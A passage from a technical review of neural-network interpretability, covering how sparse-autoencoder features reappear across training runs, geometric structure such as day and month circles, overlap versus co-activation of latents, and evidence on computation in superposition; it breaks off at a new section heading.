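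Shi and colleagues object that the meta-SAE takes apart only the decoder's weights and doesn't test whether the model uses the parts separately. The model might really have a direction for Einstein that resembles those for related concepts. But the results show that agreement between seeds is too weak a test. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a match in the other at 0.7 or above. Two seeds can give almost the same directions at one size even though a larger dictionary gives different directions with different overlaps.

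### When only a subspace reappears

A latent can fail to reappear because the next run missed the part of the activations it captured, or because that run represented the same part with different directions. In the earlier example of two features that are always active, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane fits equally well. One run may learn (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another may learn (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are different directions in the same plane.

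Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions and 20 lay together in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The SAEs found the 80 generic features in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. What the SAEs learned about the plane was still more similar across runs than expected by chance. The 20 features had definite directions and angles between them, so when latents fail to reappear, we can't read the angles off a dictionary, but the model may still have preferred directions.

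For the GPT-2 dictionaries, they computed the effective rank of each run's unstable decoder directions, which estimates how many dimensions those directions use. It was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main axes of one run's unstable directions also captured almost as much of another run's unstable directions as that run's own main axes did.

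This evidence is weaker than it sounds. An effective rank of 59% means about 450 dimensions, and a random direction already has 59% of its squared length in any 450-dimensional subspace. The activations also vary more along some axes than others. Random directions drawn with the covariance of the activations would therefore favour the same axes in every run, even if no run had learned a feature. To link the shared subspace to features, one would need to show that it reappears more reliably than it does for such random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

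Features that need several dimensions cause a related problem. Suppose the months lie around a circle in a plane and an SAE may use only one latent for each. Keeping the error below 10% of the circle's radius takes 32 directions spaced 11.25 degrees apart, and halving the error takes about twice as many. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves more generally that the number of directions grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks, unless the SAE can activate as many latents at once as the feature has dimensions.

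Neighbours among the 32 directions have a similarity of 0.98. Another run might place its 32 directions halfway between them, 5.6 degrees away, and every latent would then have a match with a similarity of 0.995. Comparing the two seeds, we would count 32 stable latents, though the model has a single circular feature. Two runs can therefore agree almost perfectly even when the exact placement of their directions is arbitrary.

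Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE whose units are small subspaces. It activates a few groups of directions at a time and places no sparsity limit on the directions within a group. In an ordinary SAE for Mistral-7B, they traced the months mainly to 12 latents. Their method needed two groups, one of which contained all the months in a ring, in calendar order. On GPT-2, it reduced absorption but also made the reconstruction less accurate. The directions inside a group are chosen for convenience, so only the angles between groups could reflect the model's geometry, and even then the same groups would have to reappear in other runs.

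### Angles between subspaces

Principal angles measure how two subspaces are oriented relative to each other, regardless of the basis used for each. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, but using only directions at right angles to those already chosen in the same subspace.

To compute the principal angles between two groups of decoder directions, we first put each group's directions into its own matrix. We then use a singular value decomposition of each matrix to find perpendicular unit vectors that span the group, dropping axes with almost no weight. If these vectors are the columns of Q₁ for one group and Q₂ for the other, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

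Suppose the first subspace is the plane of the first two axes in four dimensions, and the second is spanned by (0.5, 0, 0.87, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The principal angles between them have cosines 0.5 and 0, so they are 60 and 90 degrees. One run might give (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) as directions for the first plane, and another might give the same pair rotated by 45 degrees within the plane. Their overlaps with (0.5, 0, 0.87, 0) are 0.5 and 0 in the first run and 0.35 and −0.35 in the second, but the principal angles are the same in both.

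Angles near 0 degrees between two runs' versions of one group mean that the subspace reappeared. The same calculation can also compare different groups, where angles near 90 degrees support the claim that features are nearly orthogonal. Dalili and Mahdavi define the coherence μ of two subspaces as the largest inner product between unit vectors from each, which is the cosine of the smallest principal angle. They assume that μ is small and that fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) features are active at once.

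Chance overlap is higher for subspaces than for single directions. At width 2,304, two random directions typically overlap by 0.02, but two random ten-dimensional subspaces contain a pair of directions that overlap by about 0.12. Even at that level, the condition above allows only four active features. Two subspaces must share directions if their dimensions add up to more than the width of the space. For example, two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space share at least 132 dimensions, so principal angles are informative only for small groups.

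The groups also have to be chosen without using the overlaps, or the result would partly follow from that choice. One alternative is to group latents that fire together. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues tried such statistics on Llama 3.1 8B, and that they separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures when decoder similarity didn't. Bhalla and colleagues also found that decoder directions agreed weakly overall, but more strongly within a single concept.

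### Measuring overlaps among matched latents

For latents that reappear, we can measure overlaps directly, but the usual matching threshold of 0.7 is too low because it accepts directions up to 45.6 degrees apart. The absorbed direction (0.71, 0.71) and the correct direction (0, 1) have a similarity of 0.71, so a dictionary with absorption and one without it would count as fully matched, even though the overlap with (1, 0) is 0.71 with absorption and 0 without it. Gerasimov and colleagues also used 0.7 when they pooled latents from several runs and removed duplicates. Their pooled dictionary reconstructs well and is more stable, but it starts without any pair above 0.7, so we can't use its overlaps to estimate how common close pairs are.

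A safer test is to compare the overlaps themselves. This means matching the latents one to one, keeping the pairs whose encoder and decoder directions both agree, and plotting the overlap between each two latents in A against the overlap between their partners in B. Points near the diagonal are overlaps that are similar in both runs. A high correlation between the two sets of values isn't enough by itself, because a shared bias would also produce one.

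Two runs can also correct for noise in the directions. Suppose each run finds a true direction wᵢ plus an error, and the errors are unrelated between runs and at right angles to the features. Let cᵢ be the cosine similarity between the two runs' versions of latent i. The overlap between features i and j is then approximately

wᵢ·wⱼ ≈ (vᵢᴬ·vⱼᴮ) / √(cᵢcⱼ)

The numerator takes one latent from each run, so an error that pulls two latents together within a single run doesn't affect it. In the nearly frozen example, two features with an overlap of 0.5 appear to overlap by 0.18, and the two runs' versions of each latent agree at 0.36. Dividing 0.18 by 0.36 recovers the original 0.5. The division doesn't correct errors that both runs share, such as absorption.

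If only matched latents are kept, the null model needs one random direction for each of them. Discarding unmatched latents also breaks up close pairs, just as features missing from the dictionary do, so it helps to record each matched latent's nearest neighbour both among the matched latents and in the whole dictionary. Stable latents fire more often than unstable ones, so the matched set over-represents frequent features even more than the dictionary does.

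## Are the remaining overlaps crowding or meaningful structure?

Suppose the directions for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" overlap by 0.5 in two dictionaries trained from different seeds, and neither splitting nor absorption explains the overlap. It could still be due to either crowding or meaningful structure. If features overlap only because the layer has too few dimensions, "Tuesday" should be as likely to overlap with "tax law" as with "Wednesday". If overlaps carry meaning, related features should lie close together in a recognisable order, such as the order of the days of the week.

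### Mendel's argument and the replies

The online essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) argues that where each feature direction lies also carries information. Suppose someone had to build an equivalent layer after being given a list of every feature in words and being told that each activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. If superposition fully explained the layer, they could choose any nearly orthogonal set of directions. Mendel thinks this copy would be less useful to the model than the original.

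The main evidence for meaningful structure is that the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order. Mendel also points to feature splitting and to two-dimensional maps of decoder directions, where related latents appear close together. Both are weaker evidence, because splitting can create close neighbours even if the model's own features are orthogonal. Mendel suspects there is far more structure than anyone has noticed. Circles are easy to see because they fit in a plane, and researchers already knew to look for them from networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

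A co-author of the study that found the circles replied that most of the clusters of latents they had inspected, 500 for GPT-2 small and about 2,000 for Mistral 7B, showed no obvious structure. In Mistral, only the days and the months seemed clearly interesting. The co-author acknowledged that the method might be too limited, or that plots of a few principal axes might hide any structure. So the inspection doesn't refute Mendel, but it leaves little support for the claim that such structure is everywhere.

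Other readers objected to the essay's concession that the description can include correlations between features. If "correlations" means the overlaps themselves, they determine every direction up to a rotation of the whole set, which leaves nothing about the geometry to explain. If it means how often features occur together, the concession becomes a testable claim about where overlaps come from. One reader proposed a version of the superposition hypothesis that could be proved false, in which the total interference on a feature matters but not which other features cause it.

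### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the circles by grouping the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity. They expected a two-dimensional feature to appear as one cluster, since an SAE covers it with many overlapping directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's latents alone and plotted them along their principal axes. The days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in order.

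They then tested whether such a ring is really one two-dimensional feature. A cloud of points in a plane is reducible if some rotation turns it into two simpler features that are either independent of each other or never active together. To test for independence, they rotated the cloud through all angles and measured how much information the two coordinates carried about each other. For the days of the week, this was at least 0.95 bits at every angle. To test whether the two features were never active together, they looked for the narrow band across the plane that contained the most points, and the best band held 47.5% of them. A perfect circle counts as irreducible on both tests because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to two values, and no narrow band holds most of the points.

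The days ranked 9th of the 1,000 clusters on a combination of the two scores, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the scores differently moved the months to 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

Crowding could produce a ring, since the toy models arranged five unrelated features in a pentagon, but it doesn't easily explain why the days and months appear in calendar order. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days in a ring and about 20 million ways to arrange twelve months. Even in a search through thousands of clusters, the months would be unlikely to appear in calendar order by chance.

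Engels and colleagues also showed that some models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. In Mistral, the plane identified from SAE clusters worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the prompts. Also in Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" fell between Monday and Tuesday on the circle, as expected if the angle represents time rather than just seven separate labels.

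Engels and colleagues revise the hypothesis so that each feature may occupy a small subspace, and these subspaces are nearly orthogonal to each other. Directions within a feature can then overlap freely. But their clusters can't confirm that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, because the clustering method groups close directions together.

GPT-2 has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 day arithmetic problems and 10 of the 144 month problems right, about as many as it would by guessing. So the circles probably didn't arise because the model needed them for this kind of calculation.

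### When an overlap helps

The remaining overlaps may arise because related features tend to occur together, so interference between them improves the reading of each feature more often than it distorts it.

Suppose a network stores "December" and "Christmas" along directions with a squared length of 0.6 instead of 1. It reads each word by taking the inner product of the activation with that word's direction. Of 1,000 passages, 40 contain both words, 10 contain only "Christmas" and 20 contain only "December". The table compares the reading of "Christmas" when the two directions are at right angles with the reading when their inner product is 0.3, which is an overlap of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

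| Words present | Passages | Correct value | Reading at right angles | Reading with overlap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "Christmas" only | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "December" only | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 930 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At right angles, the squared errors add up to 50 × 0.16 = 8. With the overlap, they add up to 0.4 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.8, because the false alarms on "December" add less error than the better readings remove. The total error in reading "December" also falls, from 9.6 to 4.5.

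More generally, let L be the squared length of the "Christmas" direction, g its inner product with "December", p the share of passages that contain "December", and q the share that contain both. Compared with g = 0, the average squared error for "Christmas" changes by

p g² − 2q(1 − L) g

which is lowest at

g = (1 − L) × q/p

The ratio q/p is the probability that a passage containing "December" also contains "Christmas". Here it is two thirds, so the best inner product is 0.27. If "December" appeared alone in 100 passages instead of 20, an inner product of 0.3 would do more harm than good.

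The factor 1 − L is the part of the signal that "Christmas" doesn't supply itself. If its direction has full length, this factor is zero and any positive overlap increases the error. Overlap therefore helps only if features occur together and the network stores them at less than full strength, which it may do when dimensions are scarce. So an overlap can reflect meaningful structure and still exist only because the network has too few dimensions.

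### Compressing bags of words

Prieto and colleagues built their word-compression network to study this effect with realistic correlations. They merged every 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text into one sample and recorded only which of the 10,000 words appeared in it. They used the network from the toy models, which has a ReLU at the output, and trained it on 1.6 million samples. For comparison, they also trained a version without the ReLU.

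The version without the ReLU learns the m axes along which the data vary most. The squared lengths of its word directions add up to m, so with 200 dimensions for 10,000 words the average squared length is 0.02. If the data really varied along only 200 axes, the remaining 98% of an average word's reading would come from other words, and the reading would be exact. Real text fits this pattern only approximately, so some error remains.

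A network needs longer vectors to filter out interference with the ReLU than to make use of helpful overlaps. Each word's vector needs a squared length of about 1, so the total squared length grows with the number of words stored. Prieto and colleagues therefore expected weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, to push even the network with a ReLU towards helpful overlaps.

They call a feature linearly superposed if its direction overlaps with others but a linear reader can still recover it to a stated accuracy. In non-linear superposition, only a reader with a nonlinearity such as a ReLU can recover it. The earlier encoding of two opposite features in one dimension is an example of non-linear superposition.

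A small experiment with artificial data shows both kinds of overlap. Its twelve features were correlated in a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a ring, as a linear network did. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension.

With Wikipedia text, related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but strengthened again when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring that reflects how often they appear together in the text. January, for example, appears more often with December and February than with August. No two months were orthogonal, yet a linear reader recovered them with an R² of 0.98. As the network grew, the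 months moved towards right angles earlier than Roman numerals did, probably because months are more common and worth more space.

In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear reader recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with the ReLU, for a total of 4,595, or nearly six per dimension. Recovery of some of these words depended on other words in the input. "Beatles", for example, had an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text but almost zero when it was the only word in the input, because the network inferred it largely from words that often appear with it, such as the band members' surnames. The ReLU and a negative offset prevented false positives when those words appeared without "Beatles".

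The claim about the number of features therefore needs a stricter test when features are correlated. A readout can score well on a feature that the activation barely represents if other features predict it. Prieto and colleagues also found that words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered with related words, so clustering doesn't show that the network can recover the individual features.

Some orderly arrangements have nothing to do with words or features occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, showing it each pair only once so that no two numbers were correlated. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it represented each one by sines and cosines that it used to add them. When the researchers kept these sines and cosines but replaced more than 90% of the dimensions with their averages, 94% of the answers were still correct,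 compared with 3% when they removed the sines and cosines. Such circles can exist without superposition, because the network stores only a few quantities and the numbers are points in the space those quantities define.

### Circles from word statistics

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a different task from listing the words in a passage. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, starting from word embedding models. These models learn a vector for each word from how often it appears near other words. The inner products between the vectors approximate a table that compares how often each pair of words occurs together to how often it would by chance.

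Suppose the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sine and cosine waves. In real text, the wave that completes one cycle per year is the strongest. It gives month number t the coordinates

(cos(2πt/12), sin(2πt/12))

which puts the months on a circle in calendar order. Weaker waves with more cycles per year add ripples. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

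At moderate embedding sizes, the months still formed a circle even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the time of year affecting many other words too, so that each month still appears with characteristic words. Two features that never occur together can therefore have overlapping directions because they occur with the same other features.

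The two explanations predict different results when a model has more dimensions. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, the circle disappears with enough dimensions. The derivation of Karkada and colleagues assumes enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, so its circle doesn't depend on a shortage of them. The results differ because the first network has to report each word exactly, while the second has to reproduce how words occur together. Comparing the same features in language models of different widths, trained on the same text, might show which network is the better analogy.

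### Structure at three scales

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure at three scales among the Gemma Scope decoder directions for Gemma 2 2B. At the smallest scale, they searched for parallelograms, such as the one formed when the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search found mostly noise. They then used the model's activations for known word pairs, such as countries and capitals, instead of decoder directions. The parallelograms became much clearer once they removed directions unrelated to the relation between the words, including one that mainly tracked word length.

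This is weak evidence about decoder directions. Li and colleagues chose what to remove using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the axes that best separate groups the researcher has already labelled. With enough dimensions and few examples, this method can separate even arbitrary groups, so the result needs a comparison with shuffled labels.

The evidence at the middle scale is better. Li and colleagues divided text from 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired in each block. They grouped latents that tended to fire in the same blocks, without looking at their directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. The agreement between these groups and groups based on decoder directions was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled group labels. A classifier could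 also predict a latent's group from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

Shuffling the labels is a good control for testing which features overlap. It keeps the dictionary's directions fixed, so their uneven distribution can't produce the result by itself, as it might in a comparison with isotropic random directions. Firing frequency may still influence both groupings, but shuffling labels only among latents of similar frequency would control for this.

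But a result can be a huge number of standard deviations from chance even when the overlaps are small. Suppose all directions are random at width 2,304, except that code latents have an extra component of 0.1 and prose latents one of −0.1 along the same axis. The random part along that axis is typically about 0.02, so a classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly. The average overlap would be only 0.01 within a group and −0.01 between groups. Nearly every pair could still count as nearly orthogonal, even though the overlaps were not random.

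At the largest scale, Li and colleagues studied the overall shape of the set of directions. The variances along its principal axes fall off as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 in the first and last layers they highlight. They compared this with an isotropic cloud, a baseline that is easy to rule out. Even with an exponent of −0.47, the 100 largest axes, which they used for the fit, have an effective dimension of about 70, so the variance is moderately uneven across them.

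They also compared the clustering of the directions with that of a normal distribution with the same covariance, which is the fairer null model. They report strong clustering, especially in the middle layers. However, the caption of their plot describes less clustering in those layers, and the printed formula for the entropy of the normal distribution lacks a factor of ½, so it's hard to know how much clustering remains after accounting for the covariance.

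In an experiment posted online, researchers used automatic descriptions to pick 20 pairs of Gemma Scope latents with opposite meanings, such as happiness and sadness. Their average overlap was about the same as that of randomly chosen pairs. Some of the closest pairs in the dictionary also looked unrelated. At layer 10, for example, latents described as being about weather and scientific terminology had an overlap of 0.92. The researchers don't mention removing dead latents, and automatic descriptions can be wrong. Still, the results suggest that latents with related meanings don't always have similar directions.

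### Plotting overlap against co-activation

The explanations can be compared by plotting two numbers for every pair of latents: the overlap of their decoder directions and a measure of how often they are active together. Li and colleagues found that the phi coefficient matched the geometry best. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it corrects for how common each latent is. If two latents each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks and share 40 of them, it is

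(40 × 840 − 60 × 60) / (100 × 900) = 0.33

where 840 is the number of blocks in which neither fires. If they were independent, they would share about 10 blocks and the coefficient would be 0.

The sign of an overlap is needed to tell whether it is helpful or harmful. The weighted overlap described earlier loses the sign because it squares the overlap, though squaring is right for measuring the amount of interference.

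| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Crowding, with random placement | No relation between overlap and co-activation |
| Crowding, with interference kept low | Latents that fire together have overlaps near zero or below; larger positive overlaps occur among latents that rarely do |
| Helpful interference | Overlap rises with co-activation |
| Shared quantity, such as an angle | Overlap follows the values represented, even for latents that never fire together |

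The second row follows because only active features interfere. If some overlaps are unavoidable and all interference acts as noise, the model performs best when the overlapping features are never active together. Crowding therefore predicts a flat plot only if the placement is random. If training improves the placement, related features should be further apart than unrelated ones, which is the opposite of what helpful interference predicts.

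Li and colleagues made a simple version of this plot. For each latent, they computed the phi coefficient with its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and with a randomly chosen latent. At layer 12, close neighbours fired in the same blocks more often than random pairs did, though the relation was weaker at layer 0. This counts against random placement in that dictionary and is what we would expect from helpful interference.

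Leask and colleagues report a much tighter relation between similarity of direction and similarity of activation. They compared latents from two GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes and found an R² of 0.87 among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Many of those pairs are probably the same feature found twice, so they would fire together anyway. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how two different features in one dictionary are related.

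How closely two latents' directions align does not mathematically determine how often they fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs exactly even when two latents have identical directions and never fire together, or have orthogonal directions and always fire together. Any relation in the plot therefore reflects the activations or the dictionary's training.

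### How splitting and absorption distort the plot

Splitting produces pairs of latents that overlap heavily but never fire on the same token. In the earlier punctuation example, the latents for commas and full stops overlapped by 0.5 although the underlying features were orthogonal. Counting by token therefore makes it look as if the model places overlaps where they do no harm. But the two latents almost always fire in the same blocks of 256 tokens, so counting by block makes the overlap look like helpful interference. The same artefact can support either explanation, depending on the length of text used to count joint firing.

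Absorption can distort both the measured overlap and the measured co-activation of the same pair. In the earlier example, the features "starts with S" and "short" have orthogonal directions and occur together on every "short". After absorption, the "starts with S" latent does not fire on that word, and the plot shows an overlap of 0.71 with no co-activation when counted by token. If the model had used a helpful overlap between a general feature and its special cases, absorption would hide the co-activation that explains it.

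Hedging creates a less obvious false relation in block counts. If a small dictionary has no latent for "this text is code", many code latents may each include a small component of that direction. They then overlap slightly and fire in the same documents. This could at least partly explain the groups that Li and colleagues found, since a shared component of 0.1 is enough to separate the groups.

Counting by token avoids some of these problems but can make related latents look unrelated. "January" and "February", for example, never occupy the same token, although they often appear in the same paragraph. The co-author who replied to Mendel also reported that clustering latents by how often they fired together produced nothing as interesting as clustering them by direction. Plotting the relation for single tokens, sentences and longer blocks would show whether it depends on the length of text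 used.

A second dictionary can help identify splits. Suvorikova and colleagues consider a latent in one dictionary that corresponds to several in another, all with the same direction but each active on a different part of the inputs. They measure the co-activation of two latents by multiplying their strengths on each input, averaging the products, and dividing by the root-mean-square strength of each latent. If the original latent splits into two equal halves, its co-activation with each half is 0.71, while the co-activation between the halves is 0. So if two latents point in similar directions and never fire together, but each fires with the same latent in a smaller dictionary, they are likely to be parts of a split.

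Testing the role of absorption requires other evidence, because both dictionaries may contain it. Repeating the plot with a Matryoshka SAE, in which absorption is much rarer, would show whether the relation depends on absorption. Another option, which Prieto and colleagues suggest for future work, is to train SAEs on their word-compression network. The network's true directions are known and how often words co-occur can be counted directly, so researchers could check how closely a dictionary's plot matches the true one before relying on the same plot for a language model.

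## Does the model benefit from the arrangement?

An untrained transformer can satisfy the claims about geometry and number without gaining anything from the arrangement. A trained model benefits from the geometry only if its later layers depend on it. If they do, they should read features correctly despite interference and remove small errors before they build up, and the model's predictions should get worse if its features overlap more. A probe, which is a classifier that a researcher trains on activations, can't establish any of this because it shows what can be read from an activation, not what the model does read.

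Edits to activations are better evidence, but they show only that a model uses particular directions. They don't show whether it benefits from packing many of them into one space. Swapping name directions changed GPT-2's answers, and moving an activation around the circle of weekdays changed Mistral's. Both edits would have worked just as well if the models had only a few features, all at right angles.

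### Loss and width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested whether superposition lowers the loss, the prediction error that training minimises. They took the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, made some features more frequent than others, and used weight decay to control superposition without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to almost zero, so the network stores only the frequent ones. To make it store every feature, they reversed the weight decay so that it pushes all the vectors towards length one.

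Suppose there are 1,000 features, one active at a time on average, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. A network with 50 dimensions that stores the 50 most frequent features at right angles misses 40% of the feature appearances. With 100 dimensions it misses 31%, so doubling the width lowers the loss by less than a quarter. If the network stores all 1,000 features instead, the error comes from interference between them. The squared error is proportional to the mean squared overlap, which is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so doubling the width halves the loss.

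The trained toy networks' loss fell roughly as 1/m over a wide range of frequency distributions, but it fell faster when frequencies fell faster than about 1/rank^1.5. At equal width, networks with more superposition had lower loss, which is direct evidence of a benefit in the toy model.

For language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output layer, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token. In four model families with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters, the mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with

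loss = C/m^α + constant

where the constant stands for error that no amount of width removes, such as the unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, and figures from an earlier study of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. The toy model predicts 1.

The agreement is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that language models arrange features well. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so the overlaps would scale this way even if training had not arranged them at all. The measurement also covers only the output layer, and the features that SAEs are trained to find in the middle of a model may not behave like tokens.

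The loss has other possible explanations. Wider models are usually deeper, and depth lowers the loss by itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the error due to limited depth may shrink at a similar rate. They also mention a rival theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, because many parts of a wide network do the same job and their errors average out. They think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than the task needs. Fitting an exponent can't distinguish these explanations, but changing the overlaps at a fixed width could. The nearest example they cite is nGPT, an architecture that keeps weight vectors at length one and trains faster. But nGPT also fixes the length of the activations, so its faster training may have a different cause.

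### Compound words spread over several neurons

In their compound-word study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues looked inside the layers using sparse probing. They trained a probe to detect a property from only a few neurons, then lowered that number to see when detection failed. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on the Pythia models with more than a hundred properties.

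In the middle layers, single neurons could detect some properties, such as French text. Switching off one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the early layers, neurons that responded to a compound word also responded to unrelated phrases, and detecting one compound took a sum of three neurons.

Switching off the French neuron shows that the model uses it, but a feature with its own neuron is not in superposition. The compound word is spread over shared neurons, but the three-neuron sum shows only that a probe can detect it. The study also didn't compare the number of features with the number of neurons. The three neurons might instead represent finer features that each have their own neuron and coincide only on that compound. Even if features do share neurons, the sharing may not be useful. Shi and colleagues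 cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which small networks with enough neurons for every feature still put several features on one neuron because of their random starting weights.

### Storing is cheaper than computing

A layer that only stored features could hold exponentially many relative to its width. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "the word is *bank* and the text is about rivers". Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features requires far more width than storing them.

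The lower bound on network width comes from counting bits. Suppose a network design must be able to compute any list of d′ conjunctions (such as "feature 3 and feature 17"), in any order, given the right weights. The d′ outputs have d′! possible orders, so the weights must hold about d′ log₂ d′ bits. A fixed number of m × m layers with a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits. The width m must therefore grow at least as fast as √(d′ log d′).

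The table compares the requirements for computing and storing. The computing requirement assumes one layer with 16 bits per weight. The storing requirement uses the earlier formula for reading every input linearly, with at most two active features and an error below 0.5.

| Features | Width sufficient for storing | Least width for computing, by counting bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 880 | 1,100 |
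| 1 trillion | 1,800 | 1.5 million |

The limit still allows far more computed features than dimensions. At width 2,304, one such layer has enough bits for about four million outputs. Adler and Shavit construct networks that come close to their limit when at most two inputs are active. But the limit applies to designs that must handle every possible list, so a network that computes one particular list can be smaller.

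Shi and colleagues explain a simple way, found by Hänni and colleagues, to share neurons among conjunctions. Each neuron is connected to a random tenth of the input features and outputs ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of its inputs that are active. The estimate of "A and B" is the average output of the neurons connected to both A and B. If A and B are active, each of these neurons outputs 1. If A and an unrelated feature C are active, only the neurons also connected to C output 1, so the average is about 0.1 instead of 0. With 10,000 neurons, about 100 are connected to any given pair, and the same 10,000 neurons serve every pair at once.

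Because this network needs no training, a successful probe for a conjunction is weak evidence that the model computed it for a purpose. The theory is also far from practical network sizes. One proven width grows as the eighth power of log d, which is about 25 billion for a million features, before any constants.

The construction also leaves an error of about 0.1 on each output, and these errors can accumulate. If every layer adds an independent error of 0.2, the total after ten layers is typically 0.63, enough to confuse a present feature with an absent one. Hänni and colleagues therefore insert layers that push values near 0 back to 0 and values near 1 back to 1. If a language model computes with overlapping features, it should also erase small disturbances while still responding to real changes in its features, a prediction that researchers can test.

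### An advantage that came from a mixing term

Small networks can learn to compute with neurons that several features share. Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. They found that some neurons excited an unwanted output while others suppressed it, and a final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

A later result looked stronger. As Shi and colleagues recount, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute ReLU(fᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious strategy of computing 50 of these functions perfectly and ignoring the others, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

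The inputs reached the network through a fixed random embedding, whose directions overlapped, and a bypass carried them past the neurons to the output. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) showed that the task was therefore equivalent to fitting

y = ReLU(f) + Mf

where the matrix M contains the overlaps between the embedding directions. Part of the target was now a linear mixture of the features, and a network can lower its loss by fitting some of that mixture without computing any additional ReLUs. When the researchers set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even if they took a network trained with the mixing and trained it further without it. The network's weights also lay mostly along the 50 main axes of M. These were single runs, and the exact mechanism remains unclear, but the low loss was no longer evidence of computation in superposition.

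*Compressed Computation* (2025) raises a related problem about earlier toy models. When the hidden layer is narrower than the input, it is hard to tell computation in superposition from what Braun and colleagues reported, which is called compressed computation.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the bypass and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100, each less accurately, because this loss gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Suppose each ignored function has an error of 1. Ignoring 50 functions then gives a total loss of 50 in both cases. Spreading the error evenly over all 100 functions lowers the squared-error loss only if each error is below 0.71, but it lowers the fourth-power loss as long as each error is below 0.84.

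They also worked out how the network did it. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they copied one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested. This is good evidence that the network computes with shared neurons, because it comes from an intervention and not from the loss alone. Crowding alone doesn't produce sharing, since the same network with the same shortage of neurons avoided it under squared error. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, a third kind of loss, and neither experiment shows which solution it favours.

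### Do models erase small errors?

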